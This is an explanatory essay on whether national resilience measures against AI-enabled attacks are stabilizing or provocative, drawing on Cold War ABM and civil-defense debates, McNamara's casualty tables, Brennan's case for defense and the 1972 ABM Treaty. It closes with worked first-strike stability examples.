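# Are societal defenses against AI stabilizing or provocative? What the missile-defense and civil-defense debates suggest

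## What does it mean to call a defense provocative?

Societal defenses against artificial intelligence are measures that help a country withstand, limit and recover from AI-enabled attacks and AI accidents. They include secure software, data backups, disease control and emergency planning, and the capacity they create together is usually called societal resilience. Such defenses seem unobjectionable, since neither a fallout shelter nor a software patch can kill anyone. The physicist and peace activist Freeman Dyson called civil defense "the most gentle and humanitarian of all forms of defense" (quoted in Green 1984, a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank).

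During the Cold War, many strategists thought shelters and missile defenses were dangerous. They believed the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace partly because each could destroy the other's cities, and that a country able to protect its cities might stop fearing retaliation. If that reasoning carries over to AI, patching hospital computers or cleaning indoor air could in some circumstances give a rival state reason for alarm. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "provocative" means, and people have used the word in several ways.

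### What AI resilience covers

The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* places resilience outside the AI model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can cheaply strip the safeguards from many openly released models, capable systems keep getting cheaper to build, and attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws. Some harmful use will therefore get through. The essay's example is targeted scam emails written and sent by AI, and the defenses against them have very little to do with rival states. Visible law enforcement can discourage people from sending the emails, spam filters and public warnings can keep them from working, and insurance or compensation can repay the victims.

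The American programs of 2026 are more ambitious. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and decide which to repair first. It also directed the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. The clearinghouse now operates as Gold Eagle. According to SecurityWeek, the White House says Gold Eagle is already sorting vulnerability reports, but has not named the companies taking part or the AI models in use. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's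 promises overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first.

Private money is going into defenses against disease as well. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Against biological threats, the foundation favors measures that work on any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), George Franco, a retired Army Special Forces officer, proposed something much closer to old-fashioned civil defense: local stockpiles of food, fuel and medicine, home generators, first-aid training, and procedures for running essential systems without computers. Americans normally handle a disaster by rushing help in from unaffected regions, he argues, but an AI-enabled attack could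 strike many regions at once.

### Vulnerability and retaliation

A few terms from nuclear strategy help explain why a rival might care about another country's generators and patches. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards, as nuclear retaliation would. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to installing a camera in a car and leaving nothing valuable on the seat, so that a thief looks for an easier target. A company with good backups deters extortionists in the same way, since it can restore its files without paying.

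The threat of punishment deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate afterward. The ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack is called a second-strike capability, and the usual example is missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) explained why owning bombs does not guarantee this capability. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were dispersed and heavily sheltered, any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

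He then listed six hurdles for a retaliating force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy its targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation. The last two hurdles are the other side's defenses. A country that digs shelters, for whatever reason, raises the sixth hurdle for its rival.

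When both rivals have a second-strike capability, they are mutually vulnerable because each can do unacceptable damage to the other's society even after being attacked. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, likened this to an exchange of hostages. He concluded that "inhumane" weapons, which can devastate a society but can't hit the enemy's strategic forces, may be safer because they tempt neither side to strike first. By extension, one might suspect anything that protects the hostages of being destabilizing.

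Strategists use the term damage limitation for any means of reducing the harm one would suffer in a war, including interceptors, shelters, and strikes that destroy the enemy's weapons before launch. These measures can work together. A defense that offers little safety against a full attack may offer a good deal against what is left after a first strike, as some figures from the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) show. If 5 percent of 5,000 Soviet warheads got through an American missile shield, 250 would land, enough for one on each of the 250 largest American cities. If an American first strike had already destroyed all but 200 of the Soviet warheads, the same shield would let through ten.

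Defenses also differ in what they protect. Area defense, such as the nationwide anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems that Washington and Moscow agreed to forgo in 1972, protects cities and people. Point defense, such as the interceptors around bomber bases that Wohlstetter discussed, protects particular sites. Interceptors at a bomber base help their owner retaliate but leave its cities as exposed as before, so they tend to preserve mutual vulnerability, while area defense reduces it. A similar distinction applies to software. Trump's order covers both the military's own information systems, which is roughly point defense, and the hospitals, banks and utilities that the population depends on, which is closer to area defense.

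### Three complaints

The Heritage Foundation's report summarized three separate charges by critics in order to rebut them. The first was that in a crisis, nations would put their nuclear forces on a hair trigger, anxious to fire before the adversary had finished its defensive preparations. The second was that defending people and industry would set off an arms race, as each side tried to defeat the other's defenses. The third was that a defense would look like preparation for a first strike, because presumably only a government that meant to start a war would work so hard to survive one.

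The hair-trigger charge is about first-strike stability, the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. A defense can give either side a reason to strike first. Its owner may believe that it could attack and then withstand a weakened reply. The other side, expecting this, may prefer to fire while its missiles are intact. Cold War strategists called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." One strategist quoted by the Hudson Institute thought that even a minor crisis or accident might set it off if both sides were vulnerable to a first strike.

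An arms race can start without a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to add weapons in response to the other's forces. A planner who sees a rival building interceptors may order more missiles to restore the earlier odds of getting through, perhaps years before anyone knows whether the interceptors work. The result could be very expensive and leave the risk of war about the same.

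The charge of hostile intent differs from both because it can apply even if the defense doesn't work. It depends on what a rival infers from the decision to build the defense, and the language around it can matter as much as the hardware. An official quoted by SecurityWeek on Gold Eagle spoke of bringing "a wartime footing" to the work. Trump's order, which also offers help to rural hospitals, describes a cybersecurity effort that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance." A suspicious reader abroad could interpret this language as hostile, though the clauses on hospitals and utilities support a harmless interpretation equally well.

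People often run the three charges together, but a defense can be guilty of one and innocent of the others. Take the plans to evacuate American cities, which contributors to the magazine *Worldview* debated in 1979. One critic, in *Civil Defense—the New Debate* (1979), argued that in so free a society the preparations would have to be drastic, and would signal more readiness for nuclear war than Americans intended. Another contributor to *Civil Defense—the New Debate* thought that mass evacuation would do little to reduce the disastrous effects of an attack on the population. Both could be right. A plan that saves few lives gives its owner hardly any reason to strike first and its rival hardly any reason to buy more missiles, and it may still be frightening to watch. (An actual evacuation in the middle of a crisis is a different case, since a rival that believed in it would face a deadline.)

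Interceptors around a missile field could make a first strike less attractive, because they protect the means of retaliation and leave the cities exposed. But a rival that cannot tell a local system from the first piece of a national one may build more missiles anyway.

Secrecy produces a third pattern. Suppose a government secretly closed every hole through which a rival's hackers could reach its power grid. The rival would not respond with new weapons or draw conclusions about the government's intent, because it would not know about the change. But the government would have less to fear from starting a fight.

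### The security dilemma and the walls of Athens

The security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, underlies all three complaints. It does not require malice on either side. Governments cannot see each other's intentions, and those intentions can change with the next government, so a cautious planner looks at what a rival could do. From the outside, a frightened country's shield looks much like an aggressor's. If a rival arms in response, the frightened country takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid.

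The 1979 critic of evacuation plans used an example from some 2,400 years earlier. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that after the Persian invasion, the Spartans sent an embassy to ask the Athenians not to rebuild their walls, and to help pull down those of other cities. Athens was hardly menacing at the time. Thucydides describes families returning to a city where most of the houses lay in ruins and only isolated stretches of the wall still stood.

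The Athenians answered with a trick. According to a history of Greece published by Ellopos, the statesman Themistocles had the envoys sent home with a promise that Athenian ambassadors would follow. He told his fellow ambassadors to take as long as they could, went to Sparta ahead of them, and used their absence as his excuse for not seeking an audience. Meanwhile, the whole population of Athens worked on the walls day and night.

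"What could be more innocent and defensive than a wall!" the 1979 critic wrote. But the wall was only part of what worried people. Thucydides reports that the Spartans acted mainly at the urging of their allies, who were alarmed by the new Athenian navy and by the courage the Athenians had shown against the Persians. Walls let a naval power send out its fleet and leave the city reasonably safe from armies on land. The critic objected to evacuation plans for a similar reason, finding them most provocative when combined with a buildup of nuclear arms that suggested a first-strike capability.

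The story supports the critic less well in other respects. The Athenians evidently foresaw the reaction, since they hid the work, whereas the critic worried that Americans would fail to see how their plans looked from Moscow. No clash followed at the time, either. The Spartans showed no open anger when they learned of the work, which Thucydides attributes partly to their friendly feelings toward Athens. Alarm over a defense does not always lead to action, at least between states on good terms.

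### The case that protection calms

Advocates of defense argue the opposite, that attackers have less to gain from a society they cannot coerce. Blackmail depends on the victim's fear of the threatened harm. If a city can keep its water running through a cyberattack, threatening to cut off the water gives an enemy little leverage, and carrying out the attack achieves little. This is deterrence by denial applied to a whole country. President Reagan's 1982 civil defense directive listed reducing the possibility of coercion in a crisis among its four objectives, and the Heritage Foundation added that a country with real defenses need not rely for its safety solely on threatening to kill the other side's civilians.

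Analysts at the research organization RAND have revived the argument and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about a race driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. They would deter AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, an approach inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage,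 is closely related to such threats.

The argument is strongest when an attacker hopes to gain something. It is much weaker when a rival would attack out of fear, because reducing what an attack could gain does not make that rival feel safer. The Heritage Foundation's report implicitly concedes this. It calls the Soviet lead in civil defense destabilizing because that lead might persuade the Kremlin that it could strike the United States and survive the counterattack. This is the critics' first complaint, applied to Soviet shelters. The report proposes parallel protection on both sides, which it predicts would make war less likely. The two camps therefore agreed that a one-sided defense was dangerous, but disagreed about whether two-sided defenses would be safe and whether the rivals could achieve them.

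Both sides may have a reason to build defenses against AI that has nothing to do with war. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI accidents and misuse will reduce the technology's benefits, so a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner by managing the damage better. If so, every government has a motive to invest in resilience for its own sake, which might bring about the parallel protection that the Heritage Foundation wanted. But Jackson also presents resilience as a source of advantage over other nations, and a rival could see the same measures as another attempt to beat it.

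## Why did strategists come to see the defense of cities as dangerous?

By 1966 the United States could start building a missile defense. Nike-X, the Army's ABM system, would use two nuclear-armed interceptors. Spartan would attack incoming warheads far above the atmosphere, and Sprint would intercept those that got through as they fell toward a city. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go ahead, and Congress had voted about $168 million more than the administration requested, to prepare for production.

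Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara opposed Nike-X. He doubted that it would perform as promised, but he based his main objection on the assumption that it would work fairly well. Six years later, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty in which each promised not to defend its territory against the other's missiles.

### McNamara's case to the president

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs debated the question before President Johnson in late 1966. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), General Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed defending 25 cities for about $10 billion over ten years. He thought nobody could confidently predict how the Soviets would react. He argued that a response would be very expensive for them, that their planners would be less sure of hitting their targets, and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million American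 lives. He also thought a defense would show that the United States was not "first-strike minded."

McNamara answered that if the United States built the system, the Soviet Union did nothing about it, and the United States then struck first, an estimated 70 million Soviets and only 15 million Americans would die. Soviet planners had to prepare for this case, just as American planners had to prepare for a Soviet first strike. They relied on being able to kill enough Americans with their surviving missiles to deter an attack. McNamara therefore expected them to add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million. The United States would then have to expand both its defenses and its offensive forces, and after two decades each country would have spent $30 to $40 billion and be no safer.

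Johnson asked whether the country would be better off if the Soviets did not react. McNamara agreed that it would, but called this "inconceivable."

The American figures match tables that McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared at about the same time. (Censors removed the Soviet deaths from the declassified copy, so the 70 million rests on the meeting notes.) The tables estimate American deaths, in millions, in an all-out war in 1976:

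| American defense | U.S. strikes first, no Soviet buildup | U.S. strikes first, after Soviet buildup | Soviets strike first, no buildup | Soviets strike first, after buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | n/a | 100 | n/a |
| 25 cities | 15 | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| 50 cities | 5 | 70 | 10 | 75 |

The assumed buildup is 200 new mobile missiles against the smaller defense and 650 against the larger one. It would cancel most of the protection, as McNamara argued, but not all of it. By his own estimate, the larger system would still save 25 million Americans in a war that the Soviets started. McNamara did not consider this a meaningful reduction in deaths, and much of the later dispute was about whether he was right.

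McNamara's cost estimates also depended on how much damage Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. If they would settle for 22 million American dead, one dollar of Soviet missiles could offset four dollars of American defense. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. Getting back to 80 million would presumably have cost them even more. But McNamara expected the American system to cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated, which would shift the comparison back in favor of the missiles.

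The argument assumed that Soviet leaders shared American leaders' aim. McNamara argued that if Soviet policy also aimed at deterring a first strike, "which I believe to be the case," then an American effort to limit damage would put pressure on Moscow to offset it.

On January 4, 1967, President Johnson met with his science adviser, three of the adviser's predecessors, and Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that all five opposed a heavy defense of cities. George Kistiakowsky said that deterrence was designed to prevent nuclear war, whereas an ABM system "constitutes preparation for nuclear war." Jerome Wiesner, who had spent much of his career working on defenses, predicted that more people would die in a war if both sides had ABM systems, because each side tends to overbuild when it compensates for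 the other's defenses.

This went further than McNamara's tables, in which the Soviet response leaves American deaths a little below their original level. Wiesner's prediction required the Soviets to overshoot. He had some support on this from McNamara, who had told the Chiefs in Austin that the United States itself had "over-reacted" to Soviet defenses. (How rivals actually responded to missile defenses is a longer story.)

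### Protecting weapons and protecting people

Earlier advocates of disarmament saw weapons as the danger and wanted fewer of them. Schelling's 1960 essay on arms stabilization, which compared the nuclear standoff to an exchange of hostages, started instead from the risk of surprise attack. If a war would most likely begin because one side saw an advantage in striking first, or feared that the other did, each side should want the other's retaliatory force to be safe as well as its own.

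Schelling therefore wanted to make retaliatory forces more secure, less prone to accidents and less dependent on striking quickly. He listed antimissile defenses around missile sites as one possible means. If further nuclear tests would make such defenses more feasible, he wrote, "we might look with more favor" on testing, an unusual position for an essay on arms control. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) warned that attention to surprise attack could produce "a downright reversal" of the usual answers. For example, a low ceiling on missiles could leave a country with too few to survive an enemy strike, even though the ceiling sounds like progress toward peace.

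Protecting weapons tends to stabilize the balance, but protecting people may upset it, because a population's exposure to retaliation helps deter its own side from attacking. The balance did not require the two sides to like or trust each other. Schelling thought that openly acknowledging their distrust might even make it easier for them to see what they had in common.

He was cautious about general rules, though. Each device needed its own analysis, and that analysis could go out of date. For example, a satellite that both sides welcomed as a source of warning might prove useful for finding targets a year later.

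McNamara sorted the uses of Nike-X in much the same way. He opposed defending cities against the Soviets but thought that a light system, at about $4 billion, might be worth its cost for four other purposes: protecting Minuteman missiles in their silos, stopping a Chinese attack, stopping an accidental launch, and discouraging blackmail with one or a few missiles. He estimated that about 470 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack without a defense and 730 with one, assuming the strongest Soviet force that intelligence agencies then projected for mid-1974. Nobody in Austin argued that protecting these missiles would frighten the Soviets into an arms race.

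He did see a political difficulty, because people would not understand why a government would spend billions to protect missiles and leave families exposed. The Austin notes state, "There would be a strong impulse to protect people, not missiles."

### Glassboro and San Francisco

Johnson held back from full deployment while he tried to arrange talks with the Soviets. In June 1967, he and McNamara met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Read's record, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin said that ABM systems were not the root of the world's tension, which came much more from the development of offensive weapons "beyond reason." He asked what mankind could gain by banning ABM systems while other weapons development went on. He was also "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive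 weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he complained of a commercial approach to the problem.

A photo caption at the National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's lunchtime explanation of why defenses were destabilizing. The exchange is decent evidence that the Soviets had not adopted the American theory by 1967, though people often treat it as proof that they did not share it. Kosygin also had bargaining reasons to respond as he did, since the Soviets were building a defense around Moscow and the Americans still had more missiles. The two sides were also closer than the quotations suggest. Kosygin said he would agree to consider offensive and defensive weapons together, and McNamara and Johnson replied that they had meant both all along. But Kosygin named no date for talks, and said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the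 Middle East remained unsettled.

Three months later, on September 18, McNamara made his case publicly in San Francisco. He said the United States deterred attack through an "assured-destruction capability," meaning a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the attacker's society. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said the margin was so large because planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about the enemy's capabilities and intentions.

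If both governments plan this way, each prepares for more than the other will probably do, and the other then responds to those preparations. McNamara called this an "action-reaction phenomenon." The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* summarizes his speech, in which he said that a heavy American ABM system would strongly motivate the Soviets to cancel out the advantage by adding offensive forces. He also spoke of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons, a phrase that Time's *The Missing Card* quoted.

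Then he announced that the United States would build a light ABM system to defend against China. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, a press report of the time, put the cost at $5 billion, with production to begin by the end of the year.

McNamara had told Johnson in January that the decision on a light system was "marginal." Fear of China was not overwhelming inside the White House either. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, described the Chinese as systematically cautious in military operations and saw every reason to believe that American retaliatory power would deter them. Domestic politics was more pressing. McNamara had estimated in Austin that about 40 percent of Congress would strongly favor an ABM system and 25 percent would oppose it. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian,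 he warned Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. Some people also wanted the system as something to trade away. An expert at RAND told Time that the United States had been missing a card and now had one.

The choice of China did have a strategic logic. McNamara's memorandum estimated that a light system would cut American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from 10 million to 1 million. It would cut deaths from a Soviet first strike only from 100 million to 85 million, and the Soviets could cheaply undo even that. McNamara applied the action-reaction argument less forcefully to China. He expected the Chinese arsenal to grow, but thought "relatively modest additional outlays" could probably keep the damage low well beyond 1985. He seems to have treated mutual vulnerability as a relationship between two superpowers rather than something every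 nuclear state was entitled to.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

A Pentagon announcement held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) named the new system Sentinel. The system struggled to keep support. Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, had predicted that opponents of ABM would see a thin system as "a foot in the door" and supporters would see it as grossly inadequate. McNamara also worried that a limited start would lead to a larger system. "Once you start you are pregnant," he told the January 1967 meeting. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, expected the cities left out of a 25-city plan to demand protection too, which would double the cost.

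In 1969 the Nixon administration turned Sentinel into Safeguard and shifted the emphasis from defending cities to defending missile silos. At least on paper, this put into policy Schelling's inversion, in which defending weapons is safer than defending people. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a research report for the Pentagon, found that some believers in assured destruction supported Safeguard because defended silos would help to preserve the American ability to retaliate.

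Not everyone who backed these systems accepted the theory. Some analysts wanted a thin defense against accidental or unauthorized launches. Others, including Donald Brennan, who co-wrote the report, wanted a thick defense of cities and saw thin defenses as a first step. The same radars and interceptors could serve nearly all of these purposes, which helped build support but made the system's purpose less clear.

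The Soviet reaction did not follow the theory either. In theory, Moscow should have objected to Sentinel, which defended cities, and tolerated Safeguard. A companion paper, *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), reported instead that the Soviets considered Sentinel prudent and began making hostile comments when it became Safeguard. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Boylan, Brennan and Kahn favored defenses and, by their own account, most of the Soviet criticism was about the American "military-industrial complex" rather than the system itself. Still, the comments give little sign that the Soviet government feared losing its ability to threaten American cities.

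### Brennan's case for defending people

Brennan, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, was the most persistent critic of assured destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts that he added the word "mutual" to the front of the name, which gave the policy the acronym MAD. He conceded that technology and politics might make the condition unavoidable for a time, but thought governments should look for a way out of it.

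In a 1969 article that Boylan and colleagues quote at length, he began with the number of lives a defense could save, using McNamara's later estimates. Without a significant defense, certain wars of the mid-1970s might kill 120 million Americans, more than half the population, and the country might never recover. If Soviet forces stayed the same, defenses costing $10 to $20 billion might reduce the deaths to between 10 and 40 million. Perhaps 90 percent of the population would then survive, and the economy might recover in five to ten years.

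McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought such distinctions meant little to a real political leader. One hydrogen bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder, and ten on ten cities "a disaster beyond history." Bundy's point is a good one about what deters a sane leader in peacetime, but it doesn't help much if deterrence fails, which was the possibility Brennan had in mind. McNamara had once shared Brennan's view, telling an interviewer in 1962 that there was "a vital difference" between 30 percent and 60 percent fatalities.

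All of this depended on Soviet forces staying the same. Brennan and his co-authors did not think an offensive buildup was inevitable. The Soviets had not significantly improved their bombers when the United States sharply increased its air defenses in the 1950s. They also had a long tradition of spending on defense, which McNamara himself called irrational, and might well answer an American ABM system with more defenses of their own. That would still be a kind of arms race, but it would leave each side able to kill fewer people. The report also disputed that weapons alone cause arms races. Canada, for example, had not armed itself against the United States, because the two countries had no quarrel.

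They also argued that assured destruction could itself drive a buildup, which made the doctrine partly responsible for the action-reaction cycle it warned against. The physicist Eugene Wigner had estimated that Soviet civil defense would leave only about five million people exposed as "nuclear hostages." According to a newspaper column that Boylan and colleagues quote, McNamara responded, "If true, it's not enough." A government that needs to be able to kill a fixed share of the enemy's population has to add weapons whenever the enemy gets better at protecting people, while a government that cares mainly about its own survivors does not.

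Brennan also saw defense as a practical substitute for disarmament. Large cuts in missiles would reduce possible deaths in a war just as well and more cheaply, but he thought the United States would not accept them without inspections that the Soviets would refuse. With heavy defenses in place, a few hidden missiles would matter less, so later cuts would need less inspection. Even Wiesner conceded that ABM "might be a good thing" if both sides froze their offensive forces and built only defenses. But he did not believe the freeze would hold, because as the defenses improved, people would argue that offensive forces could no longer guarantee deterrence and had to grow.

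The last part of the case was moral and constitutional. Brennan asked readers to imagine each superpower letting the other plant nuclear mines under its cities. The mines would deter war about as well as missiles did, but he thought most citizens would revolt at the suggestion that this was a sensible way to "provide for the common defense." He objected to any permanent system that would exterminate millions of civilians "by intention" if it failed. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians," he wrote, as quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*. He supported Safeguard but found it unsatisfying for the same reason. The abstract of Brennan (1969), in *For the ABM*, calls for much larger systems designed to protect people rather than retaliatory missiles.

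Boylan and colleagues complained that their opponents never answered the moral argument directly. In effect, the opponents' answer was that assured destruction would prevent the attack, so the killing would never happen. That answer depends on deterrence working for as long as the weapons exist. Brennan was also relying on something uncertain, that the two governments could move from offensive weapons to defenses without the buildup McNamara predicted. He was probably right that mutual defenses would be better than mutual hostages if both countries could install them at once. But McNamara's casualty tables cover the transition, and Brennan's best answer for that period, limits on offensive weapons, needed Soviet agreement.

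### Did either government accept vulnerability?

*Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a Princeton dissertation based largely on archives, finds that both Washington and Moscow resisted mutual vulnerability, although the debate can give the impression that only Moscow did. The technical basis for a durable standoff existed by the early to mid-1960s, but there was "never a clear or constant consensus" in either government that it would last. Each kept trying to escape the standoff by adding capabilities or changing its nuclear strategy.

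The records of the Johnson years fit this finding. The Joint Chiefs wanted American forces to be able to limit damage as well as retaliate. In Austin, Wheeler listed a reduced American first-strike capability among the possible harms of the new Soviet programs. Even McNamara, despite all he said about assured destruction, meant to keep the United States out of reach of a Chinese nuclear attack.

Milne notes that some earlier scholars read the same history differently, crediting a shared acceptance of vulnerability with making the first arms control treaties possible. The two readings are partly compatible, because a government may agree not to build a defense when it thinks the current technology is poor or too expensive, or when it wants limits on the other side's defense, without deciding that it should remain vulnerable forever.

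### What the ABM Treaty forbade

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. In the preamble, the two governments took a position close to McNamara's, that limits on ABM systems would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war (University of Minnesota, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). In Article I each country promised not to build a nationwide ABM defense or lay the groundwork for one.

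The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have a radius of up to 150 kilometers and no more than 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. A country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. Only the silo site follows Schelling's logic directly, because a site around Moscow would also defend millions of people. But 100 interceptors could not save the city from a heavy attack. Brennan and his colleagues had also argued that defending a capital would help leaders survive and negotiate an end to a war.

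Much of the rest of the treaty restricted things that might later become a national defense. It banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly. Neither country could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could guide interceptors. Neither country could transfer ABM systems to other states or place them abroad. Each would monitor the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it.

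A protocol signed in 1974 cut the limit from two sites per country to one. The Soviets kept their defense of Moscow, and the Americans chose to defend the missile silos in North Dakota. The United States dismantled its system in 1976 after operating it briefly, according to PNND's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests, and the United States withdrew in June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. The treaty covered only systems that counter strategic missiles in flight, so both countries remained free to build shelters and plan the evacuation of their cities.

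## When does a defense make striking first more tempting?

Whether a defense would tempt its owner to attack depends on how much of the enemy's force a first strike would destroy and how many of the remaining warheads the defense could stop. McNamara's casualty estimates did not settle this question.

### An illustrative example

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80 percent of the other's. For simplicity, all warheads count the same, whether they hit cities or missile silos, and none fail. If A strikes first, B retaliates with its remaining 200 warheads. If B strikes first, 1,000 warheads land on A. A would suffer less by striking first, but 200 warheads would still wreck the country, so it has good reason not to start a war.

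If A then adds interceptors that can stop up to 180 warheads, 20 get through when it strikes first and 820 when it waits. The interceptors stop 180 either way, but that is nine-tenths of a weakened retaliation and less than a fifth of a full attack.

B's position gets worse, though its missiles haven't changed. B can land 820 warheads if it strikes first but only 20 if it waits for A to attack. In a crisis, that difference could set off the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack."

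Protecting silos makes striking first less tempting. If both countries had spent the money on that instead, 600 of each side's warheads would survive a first strike. A would then face 600 warheads if it struck first and 1,000 if it waited, and either number would destroy it.

| | Warheads landing on A if A strikes first | Warheads landing on A if B strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 200 | 1,000 |
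| Only A has interceptors | 20 | 820 |
| Both have interceptors | 20 | 820 |
| Both protect their silos instead | 600 | 1,000 |
| Only A has interceptors, 10,000 warheads each | 1,820 | 9,820 |

The last row shows that the same interceptors hardly matter against a very large arsenal. But if each side had fewer than 900 warheads, the interceptors could stop the entire retaliation, so deep cuts in missiles can make an existing defense more dangerous. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) reached a related conclusion about offensive forces alone, finding that merely reducing them does little for stability and may even harm it, because the types of weapons and their basing matter more than the total.

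### Defenses on both sides

If B builds 180 interceptors too, the two countries are equal again. Each can now limit the damage to 20 warheads, but only by striking first. In its mid-1980s study of missile defense, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the U.S. Congress, considered this the worst possibility and warned that the superpowers could end up in this situation even if their defenses were about equally good.

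The office also worked through an example closer to the actual forces of the time. It assumed that the Soviets aimed 5,000 warheads at 1,000 American silos containing 2,800 warheads, while another 4,500 American warheads were on submarines at sea. Without defenses, the attack would destroy almost all the silos, and about 4,500 warheads would reach the Soviet Union in retaliation. If each side could shoot down 1,250 warheads, and the Americans could see the attack before choosing which silos to defend, they would save a quarter of the silos and the 700 warheads in them. But the Soviet defense would then shoot down 1,250 of the 5,200 retaliating warheads, leaving 3,950.

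Equal defenses therefore shrank the American retaliation. Each American interception saved an average of 0.56 American warheads, while each Soviet interception destroyed one. The United States would have needed about twice the Soviet capacity to keep its retaliation the same size. Equal defenses reduce retaliation whenever the attacking warheads outnumber those in the silos they attack. The loss was arguably unimportant here, since 3,950 warheads could devastate any country, but it would matter more as the defenses grew.

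The Office of Technology Assessment sorted defenses into five levels, from none to nearly complete protection, and thought both ends of the scale were fairly stable. A weak defense that saved some missiles would leave each side exposed to retaliation. A strong one could protect most missiles and some cities, but an enemy that concentrated on cities could still destroy many, so neither side would gain much by striking first.

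The office worried most about the middle of the scale, where a defense could save most of the missiles or most of the cities, but not both. Such a defense would fail against a full attack but might succeed against what the office called a "ragged" retaliation. Neither side would know how the other meant to use its interceptors, so the two could make very different forecasts of how a war would end. Countries trying to reach the strong end of the scale would probably have to pass through this stage. Keith Payne, an advocate of strategic defense, acknowledged in an article the office quoted that "the premium for striking first, and the penalty for waiting" could be powerfully destabilizing, especially in an acute crisis.

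As precautions, the office suggested that both sides could make their missiles harder to destroy, or rely more on bombers and cruise missiles, which are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack if the other side detects them early.

### An index of first-strike stability

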